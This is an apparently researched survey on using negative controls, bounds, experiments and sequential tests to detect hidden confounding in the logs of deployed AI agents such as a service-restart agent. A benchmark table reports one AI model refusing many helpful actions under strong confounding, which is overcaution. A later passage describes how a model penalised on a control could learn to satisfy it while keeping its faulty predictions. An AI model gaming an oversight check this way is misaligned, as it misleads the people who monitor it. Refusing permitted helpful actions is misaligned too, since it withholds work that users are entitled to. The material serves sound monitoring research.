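The reply is more convincing when the controls show widespread bias, because calibration then tends to be too cautious, which is usually safer than overconfidence. But Schuemie and colleagues also say that researchers can trust the calibrated result when the controls show little bias. This holds only if the suspected confounder affects the controls. If the developers' 40 harmless actions were routine commands that engineers issue regardless of severity, their apparent effects would cluster around zero, and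 calibration would leave the false saving highly significant. Bots and colleagues note that the method does not explicitly require each control to share the bias structure, and relies on a set large enough to represent the relevant biases.

Later work supports this concern. Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego tested several kinds of bias in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*. According to Bots and colleagues, calibration worked best when hidden confounding was the main problem and the controls shared the bias structure. Zhang (2025), in *The Fine Art of Tolerance*, proposes a version of calibration for sets in which only some controls are valid.

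Researchers now use calibration routinely on health records. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* found that 10 of 22 negative controls were significant before calibration. Afterwards, none were, and none of the eight skin diseases had a significant association with stress. The drop from 10 to none is weak evidence that calibration worked, because the same 22 controls determined the adjustment. Testing each control with a calibration based only on the others would be more informative.

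### Corrections in reinforcement learning

After correcting an estimate, developers still have to correct any agent that has already learned the wrong one. The restart agent's developers could replace its predictions of 28 and 52 minutes with the corrected estimate of 40 minutes, but an agent that plans several steps ahead needs corrected predictions at every step.

Researchers have adapted the two-control method to off-policy evaluation, which uses records of old decisions to estimate how well a new policy would perform. Most of this work estimates a policy's value without building a model of the environment. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) extended the method to agents that learn a model and plan with it.

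Their method uses the previous and current observations as two proxies for a hidden factor, such as a patient's frailty. It inverts matrices of probabilities to express the expected reward in terms of recorded observations. Assuming that these inverses exist serves the same purpose as assuming completeness. The assumption fails if the hidden factor is drawn afresh at each step, because earlier observations then carry no information about it. Severity could be a suitable hidden factor if it persisted throughout an outage and the agent made several decisions during it.

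Venkatesh and Malikopoulos tested the method on a simulated intensive care patient with four health states, three levels of treatment and a hidden risk level that was either low or high. From the second step on, the corrected model predicted the patient's condition more accurately than a model fitted directly to the records. The resulting treatment policy earned only about 1.4% more reward over 1,000 simulated episodes.

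The correction applies only to rewards. When the model predicts the next health state, it still weights the risk levels by how common they were among patients who received each treatment, the same weighting that misled the restart agent. The simulation also does not meet the method's condition that the matrices have inverses, so the proof does not explain the improvement. Health state and risk level together have eight possible values, but an observation has only four, so one of the matrices is not square and cannot be inverted.

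da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, tried a simpler method called PACE, which adjusts for a single proxy. In three simulated tasks (choosing drug doses, prices and advertising bids), a policy that used the proxy earned 65% more reward than one that ignored it. The average error in estimating a policy's value fell from about 0.39 to 0.20.

Much of the gain in reward may be unrelated to confounding. The best dose depends on the patient's hidden sensitivity, so a policy that receives a proxy for sensitivity can choose better doses even if it learned from unconfounded data. Adjusting for a single imperfect proxy also leaves some of the bias. In the restart example, comparing only outages with the same label reduces the false saving from 24 minutes to 11, while using both the label and early errors removes it. These papers do not test PACE or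 Venkatesh and Malikopoulos's method on logs from a real system, whereas epidemiologists have used double negative controls and empirical calibration on real records.

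## How do negative controls compare with experiments and other checks?

An analyst can run a negative control test only if they can find a suitable control. Other checks don't need a negative control, but they have other requirements, such as logs from many sites or permission to experiment.

### Logs can refute a simulator but not certify it

In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) studied simulators that predict how a real machine or patient will respond to a series of actions. They call a simulator correct if all its interventional predictions have the right distribution. They prove that no amount of logged data is enough to show that a simulator is correct without further assumptions.

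The proof relies on logs recording an action's outcome only in the cases where somebody took the action. In the other cases, the action could have had any outcome and the logs would be the same. The same logs therefore fit many different effects, as with the two companies that have identical restart logs, and a simulator that matches one effect is wrong if the true effect is another. An analyst can use early error counts to tell those companies apart only by assuming that whatever confounds the restarts also affects early errors.

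The usual further assumption is no hidden confounding. Cornish and colleagues accept this when the actions were random, or when the recorded state of a physical system fully determines what happens next, but they expect it to fail for most data. In one of their examples, drivers who know their brake pads are old avoid braking hard, because the car would skid. If the logs omit pad age, hard braking appears to work well. A simulator that describes only cars with new pads will then match the logs better than one that is right about the whole fleet.

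### Bounds that hold under any confounding

Cornish and colleagues try to prove a simulator wrong instead of right. To test it, they fill in the missing outcomes with the worst and best possible values.

For example, call an outage short if it ends within 30 minutes. In the original restart logs, 400 of the 1,000 outages had a restart and were short, and 100 had a restart and were long. Nobody knows how the other 500 would have gone with a restart. If none of them would have been short, restarting every time would give 400 short outages. If all of them would have been, it would give 900. So:

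0.4 ≤ P(short | do(restart)) ≤ 0.9

The true value is 0.5. A simulator that predicts 0.3 or 0.95 must be wrong, whatever guided the engineers' decisions.

If an outcome Y always lies between y₀ and y₁, the general formula for a single action a is:

E[Y | a] P(a) + y₀ (1 − P(a)) ≤ E[Y | do(a)] ≤ E[Y | a] P(a) + y₁ (1 − P(a))

The economist Charles Manski proposed bounds of this kind in 1990, and Cornish and colleagues extended them to series of actions. The gap between the bounds, as a fraction of the full range of Y, is 1 − P(a), the share of cases in which people did something other than a. The bounds are therefore tight for a common action and almost useless for a rare one. They also tend to widen with each step in a series, because fewer cases follow the whole series. Cornish and colleagues prove that narrowing them requires further assumptions.

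To allow for sampling error, the analyst calculates confidence intervals for the bound and for the simulator's average prediction, and rejects the simulator only if the prediction's interval lies entirely beyond the bound's.

### A simulator of sepsis patients

Cornish and colleagues applied the test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. They used the records of 11,677 intensive care patients with sepsis from the MIMIC-III database. The actions were hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure, grouped into 25 combinations. They used 5% of the patients to choose which predictions to test, and the rest to test them. This gave 1,442 hypotheses, each stating that one of Pulse's average predictions was not too high, or not too low, for a particular group of patients and series of doses.

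The data contradicted 85 of these hypotheses, even with the chance of any false rejection limited to 5%. Pulse's predictions were too low for blood chloride and skin temperature, and too high for sodium and glucose. Less conservative confidence intervals raised the number of rejections to 281.

Some of these failures may have come from incorrect starting values rather than from mispredicting what the drugs do. The researchers could enter each patient's initial heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure, but Pulse used default initial values for blood chemistry and temperature. All but two of the 85 rejections concerned quantities that started from default values.

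Comparing Pulse's predictions directly with the records would have been misleading, because confounding could explain a gap between them. How large a gap it could explain depends on how often doctors chose the doses in question. For bicarbonate in the blood, the test rejected Pulse's prediction for one combination of patients and doses but not for another, even though the rejected prediction was closer to the recorded averages.

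### What the bounds test and negative controls can detect

The bounds test would never detect the restart agent's fault. The agent predicts that 80% of outages will be short with a restart, as in the logs, and 80% lies between the bounds of 40% and 90%. Both bounds are the logged average mixed with an extreme value, so the logged average always lies between them. A model that has learned exactly what the logs contain will therefore pass, no matter how strong the confounding is or how many records there are. The early error counts would probably reveal the fault with about 50 outages.

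A failed bounds test is harder to dismiss than a failed negative control test. A negative control can raise a false alarm if, for example, traffic influences both restarts and early errors but not durations. A prediction outside the bounds is wrong unless the discrepancy comes from sampling error, faulty records or a change in the system since the logs began.

The bounds test can also find errors unrelated to confounding. A simulator might pass a negative control test by correctly predicting that a restart has no effect on early errors, but badly mispredict how long outages last. The bounds test is therefore most useful for simulators that engineers built from general knowledge or trained on other data, while negative controls are most useful for models trained on the logs.

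### Comparing many sites

*Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2025) presents a test for hidden confounding that compares records from many sites, such as hospitals or schools. At each site, one mechanism determines which action people take and another determines the outcome. The test assumes that these mechanisms vary independently from site to site. A hidden confounder makes them look dependent because it influences both the action and the outcome.

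Suppose that the company has several data centres. Engineers everywhere restart in 80% of minor outages and 20% of severe ones, and restarting does nothing, but the share of severe outages differs:

| Severe outages (not recorded) | Restart rate | Average duration with a restart | Average duration without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68% | 22 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 50% | 50% | 28 minutes | 52 minutes |
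| 80% | 32% | 40 minutes | 58 minutes |

An analyst who cannot see severity will find that data centres with lower restart rates have longer outages, both among outages where the engineers restarted and among those where they did not. If the engineers had restarted at random, with a different probability at each data centre, the restart rate would be unrelated to outage length within either group.

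The method, MINT, fits one regression for the action and one for the outcome at each site, then tests whether the coefficients of the two regressions vary together across sites. Karlsson and Krijthe prove that, in a linear model, a hidden confounder makes them do so if sites differ either in how people choose actions or in the confounder's average level. If people chose actions the same way at every data centre and every centre had the same mix of outages, there would be no shared variation for the test to detect.

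Karlsson and Krijthe tested MINT on records of US twin births, treating each state as a site and simulating the treatments and outcomes. MINT detected hidden confounders more often than two other methods, and it raised false alarms less than 5% of the time when the data included every confounder. One of the other methods assumes that outcomes arise in the same way at every site. In separate simulations where this assumption was false, that method raised false alarms, while MINT allowed for the differences between sites.

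MINT raised too many false alarms when its regressions fitted straight lines to curved relationships, and more flexible curves reduced its power. It can also raise a false alarm if managers tell data centres with unreliable hardware to restart less often. If each centre then decides its restarts by tossing a suitably biased coin, every centre's own estimate will be correct, but restart rates and durations will still be related across centres. Karlsson and Krijthe therefore describe a failed test as evidence against the combined assumption that there is no hidden confounding and that the mechanisms vary independently.

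### Combining analyses with different assumptions

Yang, Bhattacharya and colleagues combine several estimates of the same effect, each based on a different causal diagram, in *Statistical and Causal Robustness for Causal Null Hypothesis Tests* (2024). Suppose an analyst estimates the effect of restarting by direct comparison and again by using a rota of teams as an instrument. If restarting does nothing and at least one analysis is sound, that analysis will give an estimate near zero, so the product of the two estimates will also be near zero. A product clearly different from zero is therefore evidence of a real effect, even if the analyst does not know which analysis to trust.

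In the original restart example, the direct comparison gives −24 minutes and a valid instrument gives about 0, so the combined test would not support the claimed saving. The test can still mislead if every analysis is wrong, and it can miss a real effect if a faulty analysis happens to give an estimate near zero.

### Standard diagnostics for recommendation logs

Companies that recommend songs or products often use logs from an old policy to evaluate a new one. A common method weights each record by the probability that the new policy would choose the logged action, divided by the probability that the old policy chose it (the action's propensity). Before using the weights, analysts check that the propensities match how often each action appears in the logs, and that the average weight is close to 1.

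*Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) proves that these checks cannot detect hidden confounding when analysts estimate the propensities by counting actions in the same logs. The first check passes by definition, and the second passes because the errors in the weights cancel on average.

The restart logs show how. Engineers restarted in half of all outages, so counting gives a propensity of 0.5. The true propensities were 0.8 for minor outages and 0.2 for severe ones. For a new policy that always restarts, the weight of a restarted outage is 1 divided by its propensity, and the weight of any other outage is 0:

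| | Propensities from counting | True propensities |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a restarted minor outage | 2 | 1.25 |
| Weight of a restarted severe outage | 2 | 5 |
| Average weight over all 1,000 outages | 1 | 1 |
| Estimated duration if the agent always restarts | 28 minutes | 40 minutes |

The weights average 1 in both columns, but only the second column gives the right answer. If software had made the decisions and saved each probability at the time, the analyst could have used the second column without any record of severity.

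Jeunen and London simulated a choice between an item that appeals moderately to everyone and one that appeals strongly to a minority and not at all to the rest. The old policy mostly showed each user the item that suited them, so the niche item looked better in the logs, and the standard method favoured showing it to everybody. The method chose correctly only when the old policy was close enough to random. A negative control, such as each user's listening in the previous week, might reveal that the two items had gone to different kinds of people.

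### Checking each action before it runs

Rovai (2026), in *CIVeX*, describes a program that checks a language agent's tool calls before they run. CIVeX receives the proposed action, a causal diagram and the logs. It first determines whether the action's effect is identifiable, meaning that the diagram allows someone to calculate the effect from the logs. It then returns one of four verdicts:

- **Execute:** the effect is identifiable, the cost is acceptable, and the lower 95% confidence limit for the benefit is at least zero.
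- **Reject:** the effect is identifiable, but the lower limit is below zero or the cost is too high.
- **Experiment:** the effect is not identifiable, but the action is reversible and cheap enough to try at random.
- **Abstain:** the effect is not identifiable and an experiment would be too risky.

In one example, an agent proposes adding an index to a database. The diagram contains two confounders, query volume and write volume, and the logs record both. CIVeX adjusts for them, estimates a saving of 3.10 milliseconds with a lower limit of 2.85, and allows the action. If the diagram had also contained a hidden common cause, CIVeX's verdict would have been to experiment or abstain.

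Rovai tested CIVeX on 1,890 simulated decisions about six kinds of operation, including service restarts. Each kind helps in roughly half of its cases and does harm in the rest, so knowing the kind of operation is of little use in predicting its effect. In 840 cases, a hidden confounder is strong enough to make harmful actions look helpful and helpful ones look harmful. In the other 1,050, any hidden confounding is moderate. The score rewards taking helpful actions and refusing harmful ones, and it penalizes harmful actions more than missed opportunities.

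| | Harmful actions run, moderate confounding | Score | Harmful actions run, strong confounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of effects | 0% | 2.90 | 0% | 2.76 |
| CIVeX | 0% | 2.29 | 0% | 2.23 |
| CIVeX without experiments | 0% | 2.04 | 0% | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.2% | 2.28 | 0% | 1.65 |
| Following the association in the logs | 0% | 2.90 | 28.3% | −0.27 |
| Refusing every action | 0% | 1.43 | 0% | 0.99 |

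Claude Opus 4.7, now an older model, received the same diagram and a summary of the data. It was almost as safe as CIVeX but refused many more helpful actions under strong confounding. Following the logs worked perfectly under moderate confounding, so CIVeX's caution was a disadvantage there.

Under strong confounding, CIVeX without experiments did no better than refusing everything. The whole improvement from 0.99 to 2.23 therefore came from randomised data. The benchmark supplied these data free from an ideal experiment, whereas a real company would have to run and pay for its own.

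CIVeX is also given a diagram of where the hidden confounding lies, which it does not check. If the diagram is correct, the probability of running a harmful action is at most 5%. Rovai tested diagrams that wrongly marked recorded confounders as hidden. These errors made CIVeX more cautious, and the share of cases in which it ran a helpful action fell from 32.4% to 17.9%. Rovai did not test the more dangerous error, a diagram that omits a hidden confounder.

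Suppose the restart agent's diagram leaves out severity. CIVeX would treat the 24-minute difference as the effect of restarting, calculate a lower limit of about 22 minutes, and allow every restart. Negative controls could test the diagram before CIVeX uses it. Here, the difference in early error counts would have suggested that the diagram was missing something. Rovai did not try this. Passing the test would not prove the diagram right, but failing it would be a reason to add a hidden confounder and experiment before restarting.

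### Randomising some of the agent's actions

If a coin flip determines whether the agent restarts the service, no confounder can influence the choice, even one nobody has thought of. Comparing outcomes with and without a restart then gives the effect of restarting, apart from chance differences, without needing a diagram or a control variable.

An experiment can be small if the claimed effect is large. At the original company, outage durations have a standard deviation of 20 minutes. By Lehr's rule, about 11 outages in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a real saving of 24 minutes. Detecting a saving of 5 minutes would take 256 outages in each group, and detecting a saving of 2 minutes would take 1,600.

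The main drawback of an experiment is that some cases get the worse action. Suppose that restarts save 24 minutes and developers randomise 100 of the next 1,000 outages. About 50 outages will go without a restart and last 24 minutes longer than necessary, a total of 20 hours. That might be acceptable for a web service, but doctors could not withhold antibiotics from patients with sepsis to check a model. Some actions, such as deleting data, also cannot be undone.

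Developers can limit the risk by randomising only when both options seem acceptable, but the result then applies only to such cases. If engineers exempt severe outages, the experiment will not show whether a restart helps during them. Long series of actions are even harder to test, because just ten yes-or-no decisions have 1,024 possible combinations, too many to compare one by one.

Randomisation does not prevent detection bias, such as the false 10-minute saving when a restart clears the alarm. Outages at an outside supplier could still reveal this bias, so negative controls are useful even alongside an experiment.

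### Combining a small experiment with large logs

A small experiment can also correct what a model has learned from large logs. Suppose the company runs 20 services and has too few randomised outages to study each service separately. If confounding makes restarted outages look 12 minutes too short for every service, the developers can estimate this bias from all the randomised outages together and correct the predictions for all 20. If the bias differs between services, a single correction will be wrong for some of them.

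*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies how to compare language models with a combined design. Users choose a model and rate its output, and their tastes may influence both. For example, someone who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and also rate that model's output more highly. The design uses logs of these choices, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator that reruns any model on a saved request.

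Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the simulator are enough for a valid comparison. Let r(x, m) be the average rating of output m for request x in the experiment. The value of model a is then:

value(x, a) = E[r(x, M)], where M is an output that model a generates for x

This works because the choice of model affects the rating only through the output. The logs can make the estimate of r more precise, but they aren't needed to remove the bias.

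In one test, Jin and Syrgkanis used 20 models' summaries of 48 news articles and simulated both the users' choices and the experiment. The table shows how far the recommended model fell short of the best one with 2,000 logged ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Randomised ratings | Experiment alone | Best method using logs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |

The logs helped when there were only 20 randomised ratings, but not when there were 200. A method that used only the logs also scored 0.0128 in both rows, so confounding seems to have done little harm in this test. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well the combined methods work under strong confounding.

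The proof covers only a single request and response. In a longer conversation, later outputs depend on the user's replies, which reflect the same hidden tastes. Also, the simulator is easy to obtain only because it reruns software. The restart agent would need a simulator of how outages respond to restarts, which is the model its developers are trying to check.

### Assumptions, data and faults detected

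| Method | Main assumptions | Data needed | Faults it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative control test | The true effect on the control is zero, and the control shares the bias structure | Logs that include a suitable control | Hidden confounding and other faults that also affect the control |
| Bounds test | Records are independent, and the system has not changed | Logs and the model's predictions | Predictions too extreme for any confounding to explain, but never a model that reproduces the logs |
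| Comparison of many sites | Choices and outcomes vary independently between sites, and the regressions have the right form | Logs from many sites | Hidden confounding, if habits or the confounder's level differ between sites |
| Combined analyses | At least one analysis is sound | Logs that support each analysis | A claimed effect that depends on only some of the analyses |
| Standard log diagnostics | Propensities do not come from counting the same logs | Logs with propensities | Wrongly recorded propensities and actions that the old policy never took |
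| CIVeX | The causal diagram is correct | A diagram, logs and sometimes an experiment | Proposed actions without a demonstrated benefit |
| Randomised actions | Chance alone decides, and measurement is the same for every action | New cases in which either action is acceptable | Confounding from any source, for the actions and cases tried |
| Small experiment with large logs | The experiment is sound, and the bias has a simple form or a simulator is accurate | A few randomised cases, logs and sometimes a simulator | Confounding in the logs, often with fewer randomised cases |

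## How would the tests work as a monitor on a deployed agent?

A monitor would repeat the negative control tests as new records arrive, because a model that passes today can become confounded later. A deployed agent may keep learning from new records, and these could become misleading if, for example, engineers start overriding some of its restarts. No published deployment appears to run such a monitor for an AI agent. The closest precedents in use come from vaccine safety surveillance and online experiments.

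### Vaccine safety surveillance

After a vaccine reaches the public, researchers keep checking health records for side effects too rare to show up in trials. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2023), Schuemie, Bu and colleagues measured how often such checks raise false alarms. They used records of pandemic influenza vaccinations from 2009–2010 and 93 negative control outcomes, which are outcomes the vaccine should not cause, such as a bruised toe.

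They repeated the analysis every month for nine months, each time using all the data collected so far. One version compared vaccinated people with patients in the same months a year earlier. The other compared each person's four weeks after vaccination with their other weeks. A false alarm was a control outcome that appeared significantly more common after vaccination in at least one monthly analysis.

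They tried two corrections, MaxSPRT and empirical calibration. MaxSPRT, which the US Food and Drug Administration often uses, raises the threshold for an alarm to allow for repeated looks. To set the threshold, a computer simulates many histories in which the vaccine has no effect, records the highest value the test statistic reaches in each, and picks a value that only 5% of the histories exceed. Empirical calibration also allows for the bias seen in the other negative controls.

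| False alarms | Compared with a year earlier | Compared within each person |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

In the comparison with a year earlier, bias caused more false alarms than repeated looks did. Correcting only for repeated looks would have left the false alarm rate at more than three times the intended 5%. In simulations, both corrections tended to make the analysis miss more real effects.

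Surveillance teams also check that their methods can detect a real effect. In the Scottish and UK studies of COVID-19 vaccines that Rudan and colleagues describe, hospital admissions for poisoning, the negative control, did not rise after vaccination, as expected, while severe allergic reactions, a known side effect, increased in the first week. Without that positive control, the lack of other findings might have meant only that the method was too weak to detect them.

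### A/A tests

Companies run A/B tests by randomly assigning users to two versions of a product and comparing the results. In an A/A test the two versions are identical, so any difference beyond chance comes from a fault in the assignment, the logging or the statistics.

Microsoft's *p-Values for Your p-Values* describes a low-effort way to run these tests on stored logs. The company splits past users at random 200 times and calculates a p-value for each split. About 10 of the 200 should fall below 0.05, and the rest should spread evenly up to 1. For one metric, all 200 p-values clustered around 0.32 because a logging error had credited a single user with over a million clicks. In a typical Microsoft product, 10% to 15% of metrics failed the check.

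These simulated splits would catch similar faults in an agent's logs. They would not catch hidden confounding, because splitting users at random, like shuffling the restarts, removes any link between the groups and a confounder.

A retrospective A/A test is closer to the comparison of early errors. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* describes a change to how the Edge browser stored data that seemed to reduce users' engagement (p = 0.01), although users could not see the change. In such cases, the company runs this test by comparing the same two groups on data from before the experiment. If the groups already differed, the later difference probably came from an unlucky split.

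A/A tests can also miss interference, where users in one group affect those in the other, for instance by competing for the same stock. *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) shows that the false positive rate can stay at the intended 5% despite interference. An A/B test of two restart agents could have interference if both relied on the same engineers, and an A/A test run beforehand might not reveal it.

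### Placebo actions for AI agents

The closest work on AI agents is a benchmark rather than a deployment. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether language models can find and fix the decisive mistake in another agent's failed run. The runs took place in a simulated back office that handles refunds, recalls and stock. The model being tested picks a step and proposes a different action. The benchmark restores the exact state before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent continue from there five times.

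It also replays the agent's original action five times as a placebo, to remove credit for successes the agent would have had anyway on a second try. If the agent succeeded in 60% of runs with the new action and 20% with the old one, the new action would get credit for only 40 percentage points. The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, averaged 51.3 points on 62 failures. Hidden confounding cannot arise here because both actions start from the same state, so the placebo does not test for it.

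### A procedure for the restart agent

A monitor for the restart agent could combine parts of these precedents, though nobody has tried this. Suppose each restart really saves 10 minutes. The agent restarts the service in a random half of outages and re-estimates the saving every month from new logs. Engineers can override the agent, and the logs record only whether a restart took place. If the overrides depend on severity, they will confound the estimate again.

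1. **Choose and record the controls.** Before deployment, the developers list each control, the fault it should reveal, and why a restart cannot affect it. Early errors would cover severity, and outages at a supplier would cover faults in recording. Someone who knows the system but did not build the agent reviews the list, much as clinical experts reviewed the 93 vaccine controls.
2. **Set the tolerated bias.** If the developers can accept an error of 4 minutes in the estimated saving, they can accept a difference of 2 early errors, given the earlier ratio of 2 minutes per error.
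3. **Test as data arrive.** They compare early errors in new outages with and without a restart. After each update, they also ask the agent's model to predict early errors under both actions.
4. **Respond.** They follow rules written in advance for what happens after an alarm.

For the second step, Microsoft uses a version of the equivalence test in its alerts. It sends an alert only when the data show that a metric has moved outside a preset range. The company might ignore a page that loads two milliseconds more slowly but react to a 0.1% change in a key measure of reliability.

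This rule requires evidence of a problem before raising an alarm, whereas an ordinary equivalence test requires evidence that all is well before clearing the agent. The developers could use both. In a single test with 500 outages in each group, a difference above about 3.6 early errors would raise an alarm, and one below about 0.4 would clear the agent. If the difference fell in between, the developers would wait for more data.

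### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose the developers use 20 independent controls, each with a 5% false alarm rate. If the system is sound, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Controls that share a source of noise are less likely to produce any false alarms, but more likely to produce several at once.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the 20 controls and test each at 0.25%. Detecting the original difference of 12 early errors with 80% power would then take about 47 outages in each group instead of 25. Microsoft uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.25%, the next smallest with 0.5%, and so on up to 5%. It then finds the largest p-value within its limit and flags that control and every control with a smaller p-value. If several controls fail together,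 this flags more of them than the equal split does, which helps to locate the fault.

Testing repeatedly as data accumulates causes more false alarms. If the developers apply an ordinary 5% test to all the data so far at ten evenly spaced times, a system without faults has about a 19% chance of failing at least once. With 50 tests the chance is about 32%, and if they never stop testing, a false alarm is eventually certain.

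*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes this problem at Netflix. Before releasing new software, the company tries it on a small share of traffic. Its statistical tests were valid for a single use, but developers ran them several times during a trial to catch faults early. Netflix therefore developed tests that stay valid however often developers run them.

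### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Such a test can be built as a series of bets. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) uses this approach to check an agent's model of its environment. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the model at every step. Each bet must be fair, meaning that wealth would not grow on average if the model were right. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20. If the model is right, the chance that this ever happens during the run is at most 1 in 20, which limits the false alarm rate to 5%.

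For the restart agent, suppose the early error count is low in 80% of minor outages and high in 80% of severe ones. The monitor bets on a restart when the count is low and on no restart when it is high. A correct bet multiplies the monitor's wealth by 1.36, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.64. While the agent restarts at random and nobody overrides it, each bet is right half the time, so the average multiplier is 1.

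Suppose that engineers override the agent so often that 80% of minor outages and 20% of severe ones again get a restart. The bets are right 68% of the time, and wealth reaches 20 after about 48 outages on average. The monitor needs about 70 outages to have an 80% chance of raising an alarm. A test that the developers ran only once would need about 50 for the same chance, so being able to stop at any time adds about 20 outages.

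Weaker confounding takes much longer to detect. If the bets are right only 55% of the time, the stakes above lose money. Smaller stakes, with multipliers of 1.1 and 0.9, would make money but would need about 600 outages on average to detect the confounding.

The developers do not know in advance how strong the confounding is, so they could divide the initial wealth between the two sets of stakes. This would delay the alarm by only about 10 outages in the strong case. Kurečka and colleagues similarly average over many betting rules, and they prove that, in the long run, their monitor gathers evidence at least as fast as any single rule of the same type.

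The developers can also adjust the bets to allow for the tolerated bias. A bias of 4 minutes would make the bets right 53% of the time, so the developers would change the multipliers to 1.28 and 0.68 to keep the bets fair at that bias. This would raise the average delay under strong confounding from 48 outages to about 70.

A long period without faults also delays detection. After 500 outages without a fault, the original stakes would be almost gone, and the monitor would need roughly 570 faulty outages to recover and raise an alarm. To shorten this delay, the developers could start a new bet every month while the old ones continue. If each of 12 monthly bets had to reach 240 instead of 20 to raise an alarm, the year's false alarm rate would stay below 5%, and a new bet would detect the strong confounding after about 85 outages.

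Negative controls would complement a monitor that compares the agent's predictions with what happens. If an agent restarts in every outage, that monitor can't test its prediction for waiting. Having the agent's model predict early errors under both restarting and waiting could reveal a fault in its prediction for either action.

### From alarm to response

Most alarms will be false if faults are rare. Suppose a new fault appears in 2% of months, and each monthly test has a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. In 1,000 months, the test would detect 16 of 20 faults and raise 49 false alarms, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be real. The first response to an alarm should therefore take little effort.

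An investigation would check whether the records are correct, whether the control is still valid, and who made the decisions. In an example from Microsoft, one group in an experiment had more users than expected because an earlier bug had given some users duplicate device identifiers, and one version of the product was still reading the old ones. The team fixed the problem and started the experiment again. The restart agent's developers might find that engineers had been overriding the agent. If they then logged the agent's original random choices, they could use those choices as an instrumental variable.

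If the cause remains unclear, they could run a small randomised trial in which nobody may override the agent. If outage durations have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the trial would need 64 outages in each group, by Lehr's rule, for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-minute saving. CIVeX also recommends an experiment when the logs cannot settle an action's effect and a trial is safe.

Withdrawing the action makes sense when the action could do serious or irreversible harm before a trial ends. Microsoft ranks alerts by severity and automatically shuts down some experiments when delay would be harmful. Withdrawing a restart action after a false alarm would also do harm, because each outage that a restart would have shortened lasts 10 minutes longer. An agent that deletes data should probably lose that permission at the first alarm, while one that restarts a web service could continue during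 the investigation. Developers could restore an action gradually, much as Microsoft releases a new feature to 1% of traffic, then 5%, then 10%.

### How controls change during operation

The agent's own actions can affect later values of a control. For example, a restart might clear the service's memory, so that the next outage begins with fewer errors. If the agent restarts some services more often than others, those services will also have fewer early errors, even if the agent ignores severity. The test will then fail unless the developers compare outages of the same service. If the agent restarts the service in every outage, the developers will have no outages without a restart for comparison.

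A new tool can invalidate a control. If the developers let the agent divert traffic as soon as it starts planning a restart, the diversion will reduce the errors recorded before the restart. The developers could then use only errors from before the alarm sounded as the control. They should review every control whenever the agent gains a tool or permission, because the reason for expecting no effect may no longer hold.

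The way events are recorded can also change. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes early tests of a US programme that checks vaccination records weekly. The researchers expected to find more seizures after an older whooping cough vaccine than after its replacement, but found fewer. The number of recorded seizures had changed greatly over time, most likely because data collection had improved. An agent's developers could get a similarly misleading result if they compared early errors before and after upgrading their logging system.

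A control may also stop being informative if it is used in training. Suppose the developers penalise the agent's model whenever it predicts different numbers of early errors with and without a restart. The model could learn to answer 20 both times and still predict durations of 28 and 52 minutes. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping a monitor's findings out of the agent's feedback loop, because those findings could reveal what the evaluators are looking for. Developers can still fix a fault the test reveals, but they should check the repair with controls that weren't used to make it.

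### Can an agent choose and read its own controls?

A language model could suggest controls from system documentation and past incidents. To choose well, it would have to identify which variables share a hidden cause with the outcome and which the action can affect. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark that tests related abilities.

In the benchmark's main part, an agent has to repair a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse whose yield has fallen. It can run 15 experiments on about 25 settings before recommending a fix. The fix passes if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the benchmark's best known fix. The table shows the share of systems that three leading models repaired, by the causal structure behind the fault.

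| Structure | Difficulty | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A variable looks causal because of a confounder | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| Selection | The records omit some cases | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Confounded reversal | The correlation points the wrong way | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Instrument only | Only one setting can reach the hidden cause | 65% | 83% | 61% |
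| Surrogate trap | A setting improves the reported outcome but not the real one | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Dose window | Only an intermediate dose works | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Competing causes | Two separate faults need fixing | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| Synergy pair | Two settings work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0% | 6% | 0% |

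Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 60 systems of each kind. The GPT models attempted only six of each kind, three times each, so small differences between them mean little.

The agents coped with confounding because they could experiment. But a simple program repaired 51% of the systems by ranking settings by their correlation with the outcome and then testing the top few, while the best agent repaired 53%. When an agent tried a fix that worked, it recommended that fix 95% of the time.

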